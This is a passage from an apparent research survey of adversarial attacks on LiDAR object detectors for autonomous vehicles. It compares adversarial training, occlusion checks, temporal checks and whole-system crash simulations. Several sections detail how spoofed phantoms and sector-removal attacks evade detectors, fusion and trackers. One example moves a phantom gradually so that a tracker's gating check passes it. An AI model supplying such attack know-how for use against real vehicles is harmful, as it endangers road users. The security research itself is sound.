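The next table separates the effects of learning the arrows, keeping points on the beams and smoothing the surface. All the detectors are PointPillars models trained on KITTI. The last column shows results for damaged cars of rare types from CrashD, a simulated dataset of crashed cars.

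| Deformation in training | KITTI | Waymo | Rare damaged cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.11 | 40.86 | 22.48 |
| Not learned | 76.36 | 41.62 | 21.75 |
| Learned, unconstrained | 76.82 | 40.95 | 27.55 |
| Learned, along the beams | 76.35 | 41.03 | 29.16 |
| Learned, along the beams and smoothed | 77.13 | 44.61 | 30.37 |

The full method raised average precision on Waymo by almost four points without using any Waymo data, and it did not reduce performance on KITTI. The beam constraint alone added almost nothing on Waymo. Most of the gain came from also making neighbouring points move together, so an attack consistent with the sensor's geometry may still be poor for training if it produces implausible surfaces.

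Training with learned deformations also worked as a defence. The deformations hid 63.4% of cars from an ordinary PointPillars, but only 21.8% after this training. Training with unlearned deformations left the rate at 60.0%, even though random shapes had worked well in the roof experiments. The difference may be partly due to size. Before learning, the arrows measure no more than a centimetre in each direction. If the unlearned deformations stayed that small, a fair test would need random ones as large as the learned ones.

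A follow-up, *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023), extended the method to several object classes and to segmentation, the task of labelling every point in a scan.

*Adv3D* (2023) keeps the altered car even closer to a real one. It describes each car with a few numbers learned from models of actual vehicles, and searches only within the range of those models. In simulated highway scenes, the worst shapes lowered a detector's average precision from 88.2 to 80.1. This effect is much smaller than that of most roof objects, but checking for strange cargo would not prevent it. The paper leaves training on such shapes to future work.

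### Mist and smoke

In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection* (2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues sprayed water and released smoke around a car and recorded both with a 32-beam LiDAR. They trained a generative network on the recordings and placed its output around cars in KITTI and nuScenes. If several points fall on the same beam, their program keeps the nearest, as it would for a solid object. Because mist has no fixed surface that an attacker could shape, the attack varies the cloud's density and position instead.

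With mist on both visible sides of a car, the detectors missed 83 to 95% of the cars they had found before. With smoke, they missed 76 to 93%. TED missed 87.0% of cars with mist on two sides, but only 61.0% with mist along one side.

Zheng and colleagues also trained PV-RCNN on a mixture of clean and misty scans. They conclude that this improves robustness, but they tested the retrained detector only on clean scans, so there is no evidence that detection in mist improved. Average precision for cars of medium difficulty went from 94.78 to 94.88, which shows that adding mist to the training data does no harm in clear air.

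Such a test would be worth running, since training with an artificial ring of false returns helped PointRCNN find pedestrians in real fog. But the benefit would be limited in dense mist, where returns from droplets replace returns from the car, because training can't restore measurements that the sensor never made.

### From one family of shapes to another

Robustness transfers well between types of roof cargo. After training on random lumps, PIXOR was much harder to fool with couches, tables and cabinets. The canoe remained the most effective object after both defences. It is 3.5 metres long, probably longer than almost all the random shapes, so adding longer shapes to the training would be an easy way to test whether size is the reason.

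There is little evidence beyond roof cargo. Training on deformed cars improved Lehner and colleagues' detector by 0.6 to 2.2 points of average precision when random points were missing from cars or added to them, but this did not test targeted changes. In camera-based detection, *SABER* (2025) reports that a detector trained on images attacked with PGD still lost much of its accuracy when the scene contained an adversarial 3D object, even though the object had been optimised on a different version of the network. Attacked images made up only 10% of the training data, so a larger share might have helped more.

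None of these experiments trained a LiDAR detector on roof cargo and then tested it on pedestrians with umbrellas, deformed cars or mist. Transfer would probably be limited, because cargo adds points above an otherwise normal car, deformation moves the car's own points, and mist hides them. Training could include all of these changes, but altering too many objects can make the detector less accurate. When Lehner and colleagues deformed half the cars in each scan instead of one, average precision on Waymo fell from 44.61 to 39.60, below that of ordinary training. When they deformed every car, average precision on KITTI itself dropped from 77.13 to 59.30, because the training scans no longer contained any normal cars.

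## Replayed spoofing: phantom vehicles and missing returns

A spoofer makes the sensor record something false, whereas roof cargo and deformed cars are real surfaces that the sensor measures correctly. The spoofer needs no gradients or knowledge of the network, because it can replay the returns of a real car. Since 2020 most work on such attacks has been on recognising phantoms after detection, and very little on training detectors with them.

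### A distant car moved close

A car a few metres ahead returns about 2,000 points, yet early spoofers fooled Baidu's detector with 60. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Jiachen Sun and three colleagues traced this to two situations in which a real car returns few points, when another object partly hides it and when it is far away. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 cars more than 30 metres away in the KITTI dataset, then moved each car's points to between five and eight metres in front of the sensor, with nothing in between. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN detected all the moved cars, and in 99.5% of cases the confidence score changed by less than 10%.

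A real car in plain view would return more points than these moved cars contain. One had 38, which is plausible for a car behind a van but not for one six metres away with nothing in front of it. The detectors miss this because convolutions mainly combine neighbouring cells, and the van is metres away in 3D from the car whose points it blocks. Detectors also have to recognise cars at any distance, so the number of points expected at a given distance has little influence on the result.

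The team then inserted patterns of up to 200 points into about 15,000 KITTI scans. When the patterns had more than 60 points, all three detectors reported a vehicle at the chosen spot in over 80% of scans, with confidence above their usual threshold. PointPillars and PointRCNN became easier to fool as training progressed and their average precision rose.

### Two defences based on occlusion

CARLO, the team's first defence, checks each box that a detector reports. It divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and computes the share that laser beams have passed through, which should be small for a solid car. Because this takes about 100 milliseconds per box, CARLO first computes a quicker ratio from the points in the part of the view that the box covers:

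$$g = \frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{before}}+N_{\text{inside}}+N_{\text{behind}}}.$$

If a phantom has 60 points where a real car would return 2,000, up to 1,940 beams pass through it and hit something further away, so $g$ can reach 0.97. CARLO discards boxes with a very high $g$, keeps boxes with a very low $g$, and runs the slow check on the rest.

The second defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector and requires retraining. It arranges the scan into a front view from the sensor's position, with one row per vertical angle and one column per horizontal angle. In this view, a van appears next to the car it hides. A network scores each point by how likely it is to belong to a vehicle, and the 3D detector receives that score as an extra input. Two earlier designs that combined a front view with a 3D view were as easy to fool as PointPillars, because the 3D features dominated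 the result.

| Defence | Average attack success | Success with the most points | PointPillars, clean | PointRCNN, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 80% | over 95% | 76.9 | 78.6 |
| CARLO | 5.5% | under 9.5% | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| SVF | 2.3% | under 4.5% | 74.1 | 76.6 |

*The last two columns give average precision for cars of moderate difficulty on KITTI.*

The team tried two adaptive attacks, and both failed. Against CARLO, they looked for a phantom that the detector would enclose in a smaller box, which would contain less free space. Against SVF, they tried to raise the vehicle scores of the spoofed points, but the average never reached 0.2, compared with 0.73 for real cars. Both attacks could only rotate the whole pattern around the sensor and change its distance, so an attack that moves points individually would be a harder test.

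The team also wrote that if an attacker can inject about 1,500 points in the right arrangement, no detector can distinguish the phantom from a car, and the vehicle should brake. Laser spoofers have since exceeded that number on sensors with predictable timing. A complete phantom can also hide the real points behind it, leaving an empty shadow as a car would. This weakens *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) as well, which compares the empty region behind each detected object with the one a solid object should leave.

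*Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced fixed rules with a small network that predicts whether each one-metre-square column of the scan belongs to a real object, using the points and their distance from the sensor. If too few columns in a box are predicted to be real, the system deletes the box. The network trains on clean scans alone in less than an hour, while the team reported that retraining a detector for SVF takes one to five hours. The defence removed at least 70% of phantoms in most tests across three kinds of attack, whereas the best earlier defence removed less than 30%.

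Xiao and colleagues also used PGD to attack the detector and the new network together. PointPillars detected 45% of these phantoms without the defence and 13% with it. On PointRCNN, the attack's success rate fell from 9% to 3%, but the starting rate was so low that this is weak evidence that the defence works. All the phantoms stood within ten metres and had at most 200 points, far fewer than a real car returns at that distance, so the results don't cover phantoms with a realistic number of points.

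### Training a detector on phantoms

The paper that introduced CARLO also tested the most direct remedy, retraining detectors on spoofed scans. Two patterns from a new set of 100, each with 60 points, were inserted into every KITTI training scan at places with a clear view, and two detectors were retrained. Attack success fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. Both detectors also became more than 10% worse at detecting real cars in KITTI's "hard" category, which includes the most heavily hidden ones.

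That is a poor trade because each phantom was made with the same points as a real car that is partly hidden or far away. A detector that barely uses the surrounding scene gets nearly the same input with opposite labels, so it can reject phantoms only by also rejecting hidden cars.

No later study appears to have trained a road-scene detector on replayed phantoms or on sector removal at measured rates. Evidence on newer detectors comes from attacks on normally trained networks.

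### ATLAS: recorded cars in new scenes

*ATLAS* (June 2026) applies both kinds of spoofing to Waymo's validation drives. Zhang, Panse and colleagues built twelve attacked versions of the data, with more than 460,000 scans in total. In each drive, blocks of 32 clean scans alternate with blocks of 32 attacked ones, so each attack lasts 3.2 seconds.

To create a phantom, the program takes the recorded returns of a real vehicle and places them on the ground 15 to 20 metres ahead and up to three metres to the side. Ray casting then determines, beam by beam, which points the sensor would record. Phantoms have three sizes (100–200, 300–500 and 500–1,000 points) and two kinds of motion. Some stay a fixed distance from the vehicle carrying the sensor, as if the attacker were driving alongside, while others stand still on the road like a parked car, as if the spoofer were at the roadside.

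For removals, the program follows a real vehicle and applies the measured sector deletion to it. Only scans in which the attack fires count towards the success rate.

The nine detectors include one that also uses cameras (LoGoNet), one that processes the scan in slices as they arrive (PHiM), and four that use earlier scans. PTT stores only the boxes from earlier scans, not their points. The table shows results for the largest roadside phantoms and for two sector widths. Clean mAP includes objects that are hard to see.

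| Detector | Scans used | Clean mAP | Phantoms reported | Targets missed, 20° | Targets missed, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | 1, with cameras | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
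| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

A removal attack across a 20-degree sector hides nearly every target because it deletes every point there. Across 60 degrees, the attack leaves about 10% of the points, which is enough for the better detectors to find half the targets.

A developer who looked only at mAP would not notice the phantom attack. MSF-8f produced boxes for 54% of the largest roadside phantoms, but its mAP fell only from 74.4 to 74.1. Half the scans are clean and each of the others contains one phantom among many real objects, so one extra box hardly changes mAP.

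Many of the false boxes would also pass a confidence filter. For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the reported phantoms had a confidence above 0.7. PHiM was an exception for phantoms that moved with the vehicle, with most scores below 0.4.

### Accuracy or earlier scans?

Zhang, Panse and colleagues conclude that detectors with higher clean accuracy withstand removal better but are more vulnerable to phantoms. They ranked the nine detectors on each kind of attack and found a strong negative correlation ($R^2 = 0.87$).

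The results in the table seem to divide more simply by whether a detector uses one scan or several. The five single-scan detectors reported 32 to 37% of the phantoms, and the four multi-scan detectors reported 45 to 54%. On removal at 60 degrees, the single-scan detectors missed 68 to 77% of targets and the others missed 50 to 59%. DSVT has almost the same clean mAP as MSF-8f, but its results under attack are close to those of the much weaker CenterPoint. Giving CenterPoint four scans instead of one raised its phantom rate from 32% to 45% and cut its missed targets from 77% to 59%, while its clean mAP rose by only 3.4 points. MSF and PTT start from the boxes of CenterPoint-4f, so the four multi-scan detectors aren't independent cases.

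Stacking scans is a plausible mechanism. Once the system corrects for the vehicle's own motion, a stationary phantom appears in the same place in all four scans, so it has up to four times as many points as in a single scan. Stacking also fills in real cars when an attack removes only some of their points.

The scoring rule may also exaggerate the contrast. A phantom counts as reported only if a predicted box overlaps its box with an IoU of at least 0.7, and a target counts as missed if no predicted box reaches that overlap. A detector that draws more precise boxes will therefore score worse on phantoms and better on removals, even if it finds the same objects. Repeating the evaluation with a looser threshold would show how large this effect is.

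The current scan dominates a detector's result, so earlier scans protect it only briefly during a sustained attack, and it recovers quickly afterward. With a 40-degree removal, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of targets in the first attacked scan, when its other three scans were still clean. Once all four were attacked, after less than half a second, it missed about 90%. In the first clean scan after the attack, its miss rate dropped to about 15%. PTT's miss rate fell just as quickly, from about 85% to about 10%, although 31 of its 32 stored sets of boxes still came from attacked scans.

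Adding cameras did not solve the problem either. LoGoNet missed every target at 20 degrees, and it reported 37% of the phantoms even though its cameras showed an empty road. It uses images to enrich the LiDAR features and has no step that checks whether the two sensors agree. Other fusion designs may do better, but *ATLAS* tested only this one.

### Is ground-truth sampling to blame?

Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that ground-truth sampling, a standard training step, makes detectors vulnerable to phantom vehicles. The step copies labelled objects from one scan and pastes them into another, which gives the detector more examples of each class. The usual version ignores visibility, so a pasted trailer may be fully visible behind a wall. A detector trained this way learns to classify any car-like cluster of points as a car, wherever it appears, and that includes phantoms.

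The evidence is indirect. The team considered whether the phantom results came from errors that build up over successive scans or from ground-truth sampling. To separate these explanations, they added a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) to PHiM. LOT uses neighbouring slices of the same scan to predict which areas should contain objects, averages this prediction with what the current slice shows, and discards unlikely points before detection.

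With LOT, PHiM missed fewer targets under removal (82.3% instead of 86.8% at 60 degrees) but reported more phantoms in five of six settings, with an average increase of 2.4 percentage points across all six. LOT uses no earlier scans, so errors cannot have built up over time. The team takes this as support for the view that ground-truth sampling is the cause.

The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, because ruling out one explanation supports the other only if there are no more candidates. LOT itself is an obvious third. It learned which areas are occupied from the labelled boxes of real objects, so it should give high scores to any points shaped like a car, whether or not the training data included pasted objects. It also raised PHiM's clean mAP from 49.0 to 54.3, and a detector that finds more real cars may also report more false ones. (Both scores are low because both versions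 trained on a twentieth of the Waymo data.) Retraining a detector without pasting would test the conclusion directly, but *ATLAS* reports no such test in its main text or appendices.

Such a test would take little work because the alternatives already exist. In *What You See is What You Get*, Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019) fixed ground-truth sampling in two ways. Culling deletes the parts of a pasted object that the scene would hide. Drilling keeps the object and deletes the scene points in front of it. They compared both with ordinary pasting on nuScenes, using a PointPillars detector with an added map of free space.

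| Pasting in training | mAP | Bus | Trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 39.3 | 22.7 |
| Ordinary | 33.5 | 51.1 | 27.5 |
| Culling | 32.9 | 41.6 | 25.7 |
| Drilling | 34.0 | 53.0 | 30.6 |

Giving up pasting would hurt detection of buses and trailers, but drilling keeps occlusion consistent and does slightly better than ordinary pasting. Hu and colleagues didn't test any of these detectors against spoofing.

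Drilling alone probably wouldn't stop the phantoms in *ATLAS*. They were ray cast and already obey occlusion, so a correctly pasted car resembles them more closely than a carelessly pasted one does. Better pasting keeps the detector from learning wrong things about where cars can be, but the training data still contains no car-like clusters that the detector should ignore.

### What training against phantoms would need

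A training program could paste some cars into scenes in ways that break occlusion and label them as background. These could include a sparse, distant car moved to six metres, a car in full view behind a wall, or a car with many returns behind it from beams that should have stopped at its surface. Correctly pasted cars would keep their usual label, so that the two kinds differ only in whether they fit the scene.

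The failed retraining in 2020 suggests that this also requires a different input. The phantoms used there violated the rules of occlusion, but PointPillars and PointRCNN had no direct information about which space the beams had crossed. SVF's front view provides some of this information, and the free-space map of Hu and colleagues provides it explicitly by marking every cell as free, occupied or unknown. The map takes about 24 milliseconds to compute for a 32-beam scan. With the map and drilling, PointPillars rose from 31.5 to 35.4 mAP on nuScenes, so the extra input need not reduce accuracy on clean data. Nobody has yet trained either design on phantoms labelled as background.

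Phantoms that obey every constraint need a different rule. In a single scan, a complete replayed car with a proper shadow looks the same as a real one. If a share $\pi$ of such examples carries the label "background", the average loss for a confidence score $s$ is

$$-(1-\pi)\log s - \pi\log(1-s),$$

which is smallest at $s = 1-\pi$. With one phantom in ten, the best possible detector gives every such object a confidence of 0.9, real or not, and goes on reporting phantoms. With five in ten it gives 0.5 and starts to miss real cars. More training can't improve on this, because the input doesn't contain the answer.

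A workable rule would be to label a phantom as background only if ray casting shows that the scan is impossible, and to leave other phantoms out of the training loss. The detector would still report complete phantoms, and the system would need evidence from outside the scan, such as a camera, a second LiDAR or earlier scans, to decide whether they are real.

The largest phantoms in *ATLAS* have about as many points as a car's rear returns to Waymo's main sensor at 15 to 20 metres. Those with 100 to 200 points are too sparse for a car in full view, and a detector with information about free space could in principle learn to reject them. Existing detectors already report these sparse phantoms less often. Among roadside phantoms, they reported 14 to 23% of the smallest and 32 to 54% of the largest.

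### Removal and the sectors that matter

Training against removal has a similar limit when an attack removes every point in the sector. Partial removal leaves some points for the model to use, and the damage depends on which points disappear.

You and colleagues looked for the sectors that matter most by computing how much each point of a car contributes to the detector's output. They scaled the car's points step by step from a reference position to their real positions and added up the gradients along the way. They then averaged the results over thousands of cars to get one map for the whole class. For cars five to eight metres away, the important areas lie along the edges, at one corner for PointPillars and along an L-shape for SECOND.

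On nuScenes, changing the 20 most important one-degree sectors hid 96.6% of cars from PointPillars. With the same budget, attacks on the centre of the car hid 78.3% when they shifted points and 73.5% when they deleted them. On KITTI, changing three sectors hid 97.0% of pedestrians, compared with about 74% for the central attacks.

The maps also transfer between networks. A map computed on PointPillars hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, more than SECOND's own map did (88.1%). An attacker therefore needn't know which detector a vehicle uses. Transfer could also reduce the computation needed for training, because a program could compute one map in advance and delete the listed sectors during training, without calculating new gradients for each scan. You et al. suggest adversarial training as a possible remedy but did not test it. They tested discarding attacked sectors at random, but the attack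 still succeeded 59.1% of the time after they dropped 10 of the 30 sectors. A defence that discards data from every scan would also lose real evidence.

Localisation, in which a network finds the vehicle's position by matching scans, offers some evidence that training on removals can work. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes an attack that hides selected regions of the scan. After training on 1,000 attacked samples, one network matched scans almost as reliably as before the attack. Localisation is easier than detecting a hidden car, however, because the network can still find the vehicle's position from the rest of the scene, which can't replace the hidden car's missing returns.

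Another approach is to detect the gap in returns and treat the area as unknown. You et al. reimplemented a method that looks for shadows without an object in front of them. It raised false alarms in 4,561 of 7,481 clean KITTI scans (61%), because sparse background looks much like a removed object. Training has worked against jamming, but at a stage before detection. The waveform network of Yoshida et al. restored at least 82% of hidden vehicles in simulated attacks on KITTI and nuScenes scans.

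### Checks across frames

A phantom that is perfect in one scan may still give itself away by appearing from nowhere. Cho, Cao and colleagues, in *ADoPT* (2023), use this to detect injection without retraining the detector or relying on its boxes:

1. **Prediction.** A small network, fitted afresh to each pair of scans, estimates how every point moves. An extra loss term keeps the points of one object moving together.
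2. **Alignment.** The program shifts the points of the last ten scans to where they should be now.
3. **Comparison.** It merges them with the new scan, groups nearby points into clusters and deletes every cluster that contains a predicted point.
4. **Alarm.** The clusters that remain have no history. If they add up to more than a set threshold, the system raises an alarm.

Cho and colleagues tested this on nuScenes with dense phantoms of up to 200 points and sparse ones of up to 64. They compared it with CARLO and with 3D-TC2, an earlier method that predicts the motion of detected boxes. The rates are for whole scans.

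| Check | False alarms, dense test | Dense cars found | Dense pedestrians found | False alarms, sparse test | Sparse cars found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 54.4% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 56.9% | 16.6% | 53.5% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 47.5% | 16.3% | 84.2% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 95.2% | 9.3% | 85.4% |

CARLO raised alarms almost as often on clean scans as on attacked ones, so it was little better than guessing here. Its good 2020 results on KITTI, where 99.5% of the boxes it removed were phantoms, did not carry over to this dataset. Part of the gap comes from the counting, since one wrongly flagged box makes the whole scan a false alarm. Cho and colleagues blame the false alarms on loosely fitting boxes, which are probably more common in the sparser 32-beam scans.

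ADoPT's own figures are also somewhat optimistic. Cho and colleagues tuned the clustering separately for dense and sparse phantoms, but a vehicle on the road could encounter either kind without warning. At ten scans a second, a 4.5% false-alarm rate means a false alarm roughly every two seconds, which is too often for an alarm that triggers braking.

Delay is a bigger obstacle. ADoPT takes 2.1 seconds per check, or 0.7 seconds with coarser data and about 13% lower accuracy. It targets phantoms that appear in a single scan. If a phantom persists, its points enter the history and the next prediction includes them, so the phantom no longer looks new. Cho and colleagues propose deleting spoofed points as soon as the system finds them, but the sensor records seven more scans during even the 0.7-second check. The phantoms in *ATLAS* last for 32 scans. Removal attacks, which leave no new cluster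 to find, are a task for future work.

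## Tests of whole driving systems

Adversarial training makes a vehicle safer only if fewer detector errors lead to fewer crashes and false stops. They may not, because fusion, tracking and planning lie between the detector and the brakes. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on AI in self-driving vehicles, found that only 25.4% of existing studies tested the effect on a whole driving system. For camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. The survey also cites evidence that an attack can fool a camera detector up to 98% of the time without affecting the tracker's output.

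Researchers test whole driving systems in three ways. The easiest is to run attacked recordings through the full software and examine the driving commands. The recording stays the same whatever the commands are, so the test can't show what happens after the first wrong one. In closed-loop simulation, the simulated vehicle follows the commands, and its new position determines the next scan. Tests on real vehicles capture the sensor's true behaviour, but for safety they are usually few and run at low speed.

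### From single detections to a track

A tracker usually starts a track only after several detections in about the same place, which keeps a false box in a single scan from reaching the planner. Suppose it needs three hits in five scans. If a phantom attack succeeds in each scan with probability $p$, independently of the other scans, the chance of a track is

$$q=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

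For $p=0.3$ this is $0.132+0.028+0.002$, or about 16%. The table also gives the chance over 30 scans, calculated from six separate groups of five. This chance is a lower bound, because overlapping groups give the attacker more opportunities.

| Success per scan | Track after 5 scans, independent | Track within 30 scans, independent | Track if scans succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | at least 5% | 10% |
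| 0.3 | 16% | at least 66% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 50% | at least 98% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 90% | nearly 100% | 75% |

Real scans are not independent, because successive scans are about a tenth of a second apart, show almost the same scene and go through the same network. In the extreme case, the attack works in every scan of some scenes and in no scan of others, so the chance that a track forms equals $p$ however long the attack lasts. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* provides some evidence of this dependence. Patterns of 60 spoofed points that had fooled Baidu's detector in one scan also fooled it in more than 75% of cases, on average, when the researchers inserted them into the next 15 scans.

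If a more robust detector lowered the success rate per scan from 0.5 to 0.3, the table shows that the chance of a track would fall sharply for a phantom lasting half a second. For a phantom lasting three seconds, the chance would still be at least 66% if the scans are independent. The detectors in *ATLAS* reported between a third and a half of the largest roadside phantoms, so training would have to reduce that rate greatly before the tracker could filter out the rest.

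The tracker initially protects the vehicle against removal attacks, because it keeps a known object through a few missed detections. If it drops an object after five misses in a row, an attack that hides the object in half the scans has only a 3% chance of hiding it in all of any given five consecutive scans, again assuming independence. An attack that works in 90% of scans has a 59% chance.

### When the sensors disagree

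Fusion after detection needs a rule for objects that only one sensor reports, but neither accepting nor rejecting them protects against both hidden cars and phantom ones. Suppose an attack on the LiDAR hides a real car 90% of the time, and the camera misses it 10% of the time. A system that accepts an object reported by either sensor misses the car 9% of the time, while one that requires both sensors misses it 91% of the time. Now suppose a phantom car fools the LiDAR detector 50% of the time, and the camera reports a car there 2% of the time. The system that accepts either report lets the phantom through 51% of the time, while the one that requires both does so only 1% of the time.

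In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) tested a version of Autoware that used the stricter rule: an obstacle counted only if the camera's box and the LiDAR's box overlapped by at least half. Their attack makes the sensor record strong false echoes very close to its casing. The sensor normally keeps only the strongest echo from each beam, so the false echo replaces the real one. The sensor or the driving software then removes the false point too, because it discards all points within a minimum distance (40 centimetres for the VLP-16).

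The team simulated the attack on 100 cars and 100 pedestrians from KITTI that detectors normally find with high confidence. They tested Autoware as well as Frustum-ConvNet, which looks for LiDAR points in the direction of each object in the image, and AVOD, which merges features from both sensors. The table shows the share of cars detected.

| Width of the erased sector | Frustum-ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware |
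|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (no attack) | 72% | 82% | 44% |
| 6° | 37% | 43% | 15% |
| 15° | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| 24° | 6% | 8% | 0% |

The camera images were unchanged throughout. All three designs depend on the LiDAR to locate objects in 3D, so images that still show the car can't make up for the missing points.

Fusion helps much more against crude phantoms, which are spoofed without regard to what the camera shows. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested such phantoms on four fusion detectors, and three of them reported the phantom less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNet, was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections on clean data were false.

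### Phantoms that the camera confirms

A single camera image shows an object's direction but does not directly measure its distance. A car in the image is therefore consistent with LiDAR points at any distance along the same line of sight, in a pyramid-shaped region called a frustum. Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this by placing spoofed points in front of or behind a real car, within its frustum. In one example, the real car was 25 metres away and returned 238 points. Adding 20 points about 7 metres behind it made a fusion detector report the car at the false position instead of the real one.

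They simulated more than 75 million such attacks on KITTI scenes. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination of point count and distance produced a phantom. This is a generous measure of success, because an attacker on the road can't try every combination before choosing one. The attacks also got past defences based on occlusion. CARLO, which looks for laser beams passing through a supposed object, missed at least 92% of the successful attacks, and SVF, which adds a front view to the detector, missed 90%. The fake points are in line with a real car, so they look right from the front and few beams pass through the phantom.

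Hallyburton and colleagues then fed the false detections to a tracker like those in industrial driving systems. To reject implausible jumps, the tracker compares each detection with the position it has predicted. If $z$ is the difference and $Q$ its expected covariance, it accepts the detection when

$$z^{\top}Q^{-1}z\le\tau,$$

with $\tau$ set so that 99% of genuine detections pass. In one dimension this allows a difference of 2.58 standard deviations. With an uncertainty of half a metre, an attacker could move the object by 1.3 metres at a time without setting off the check.

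In the first scene, the attack created a phantom behind a car at an intersection, 35 metres away, and moved it towards the vehicle in ten steps over two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of the ten detections and predicted an impact in just over a second. In the second scene, the tracker had a well-established track of a car ahead on a highway. Five injections within one second pulled the track away from the real car, so that it seemed to be accelerating. No cruise control ran in the test, but adaptive cruise control would respond by speeding up towards a car that was still at the same distance. Checking for sudden jumps therefore does little to stop an attacker who moves the object gradually, although two hand-picked scenes can't show how often the attack would work.

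### Attacked recordings in Apollo

The 2019 spoofing study was an early attempt to test how an attack affects driving decisions. Researchers added false obstacles two to eight metres ahead of the vehicle in recorded scans, then ran the scans through Baidu's Apollo 3.0. The planned speed dropped from 43 km/h to zero within one second. In a second scene, a vehicle waiting at a red light remained stopped after the light turned green, because Apollo goes around a stationary obstacle only if it has at least 15 metres of room.

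The first result exaggerates how abruptly a real car would stop. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires decelerating at about 12 m/s², whereas a car that needs 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h brakes at about 7 m/s². Apollo's simulation tool has no physics engine and moves the vehicle exactly as planned. The test also used only scans in which the attack had already fooled the detector, so it shows only how Apollo responds once it has detected a phantom obstacle. In a separate experiment, attacks with 60 spoofed points succeeded about 75% of the time. The researchers proposed retraining the detector on the attacks but did not try it.

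Hallyburton and colleagues used a similar method with both sensors. They recorded a drive in the LGSVL simulator, added spoofed points in the frustum of a car ahead, ran Apollo on the altered data and replayed its commands in the simulator. Apollo reported a new, nearer object and made an emergency stop in the middle of the lane. Its commands matched those of the original drive until it braked, so the recording was valid up to that moment. After that, the vehicle's position would have differed from the one in the recording. The team also wanted to see whether a spoofed object could force the vehicle to swerve, but Apollo hardly took evasive action even when a simulated car drove straight at it.

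### Crashes in closed-loop simulation

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues simulated their removal attack against Apollo 5.0 in LGSVL, with the vehicle reacting as it drove. The vehicle accelerated from rest towards 32 km/h on a single-lane road with a pedestrian or a stationary car at a crosswalk. The attack, aimed from the roadside, began at distances from 10 to 50 metres and erased a sector 5 or 10 degrees wide. The vehicle stopped more than 10 metres short of the obstacle when it was not attacked, but it could fail to stop in time when the attack hid the obstacle for only 40% of the trip.

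Timing explains why 40% can be enough. If the obstacle reappears at distance $d$ when the vehicle is travelling at speed $v$ and can brake at rate $a$, a crash is unavoidable when

$$d<\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A vehicle travelling at 32 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs 5.6 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the system confirms the object and applies the brakes. An attack that hides an obstacle early in the approach does no harm if the system detects the obstacle while the vehicle still has room to stop. A detector that recovers the object in the last 20 metres could prevent the crash, while one that is better only at long range might not.

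The simulation assumed that every point in the sector vanished, so it doesn't show what partial removal would do. The team proposed a check that raises an alarm when a scan has a gap more than one degree wide. The check passed 99.98% of clean KITTI scans, caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and took about 8 milliseconds per scan. It relies on the sector being empty, so the jamming attacks that scatter points to random distances could escape it by leaving returns in the gap.

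An attacker can also fool both sensors with one object. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) optimised the shape of a traffic cone to evade Apollo's camera and LiDAR detectors together. In the LGSVL simulator, Apollo approached at 30 km/h and hit the altered cone in all 100 runs, but stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. According to the logs, both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so the fusion step had no detections to combine. This is the clearest evidence against treating errors in successive frames as independent. However, it covers only one cone, one road and one driving system, since the 100 runs differed only in small random variations.

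### Detector scores and driving

Most training studies assume that a higher detector score means better driving. *Adv3D* partly tested that assumption by attacking a complete LiDAR-based system in ten simulated highway scenes. It searched for realistic car shapes that would disrupt detection, the prediction of other vehicles' paths, the planner, or all three together. It measured detection by average precision, and how roughly the vehicle planned to drive by lateral acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

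| Target of the attack | Average precision | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 0.261 | 0.294 |
| Detection | 69.6 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| Prediction | 83.1 | 0.254 | 0.412 |
| Planning | 86.7 | 0.324 | 0.434 |
| All three | 75.4 | 0.411 | 0.410 |

The shapes that did the most damage to the detector hardly changed the planned driving. Those aimed at the planner lowered the detector's average precision by only two points but raised jerk by 48%. The sample was small, at ten scenes, and jerk measures discomfort rather than danger, but the result suggests that training against the attacks that lower average precision most may not remove the errors that matter most for driving.

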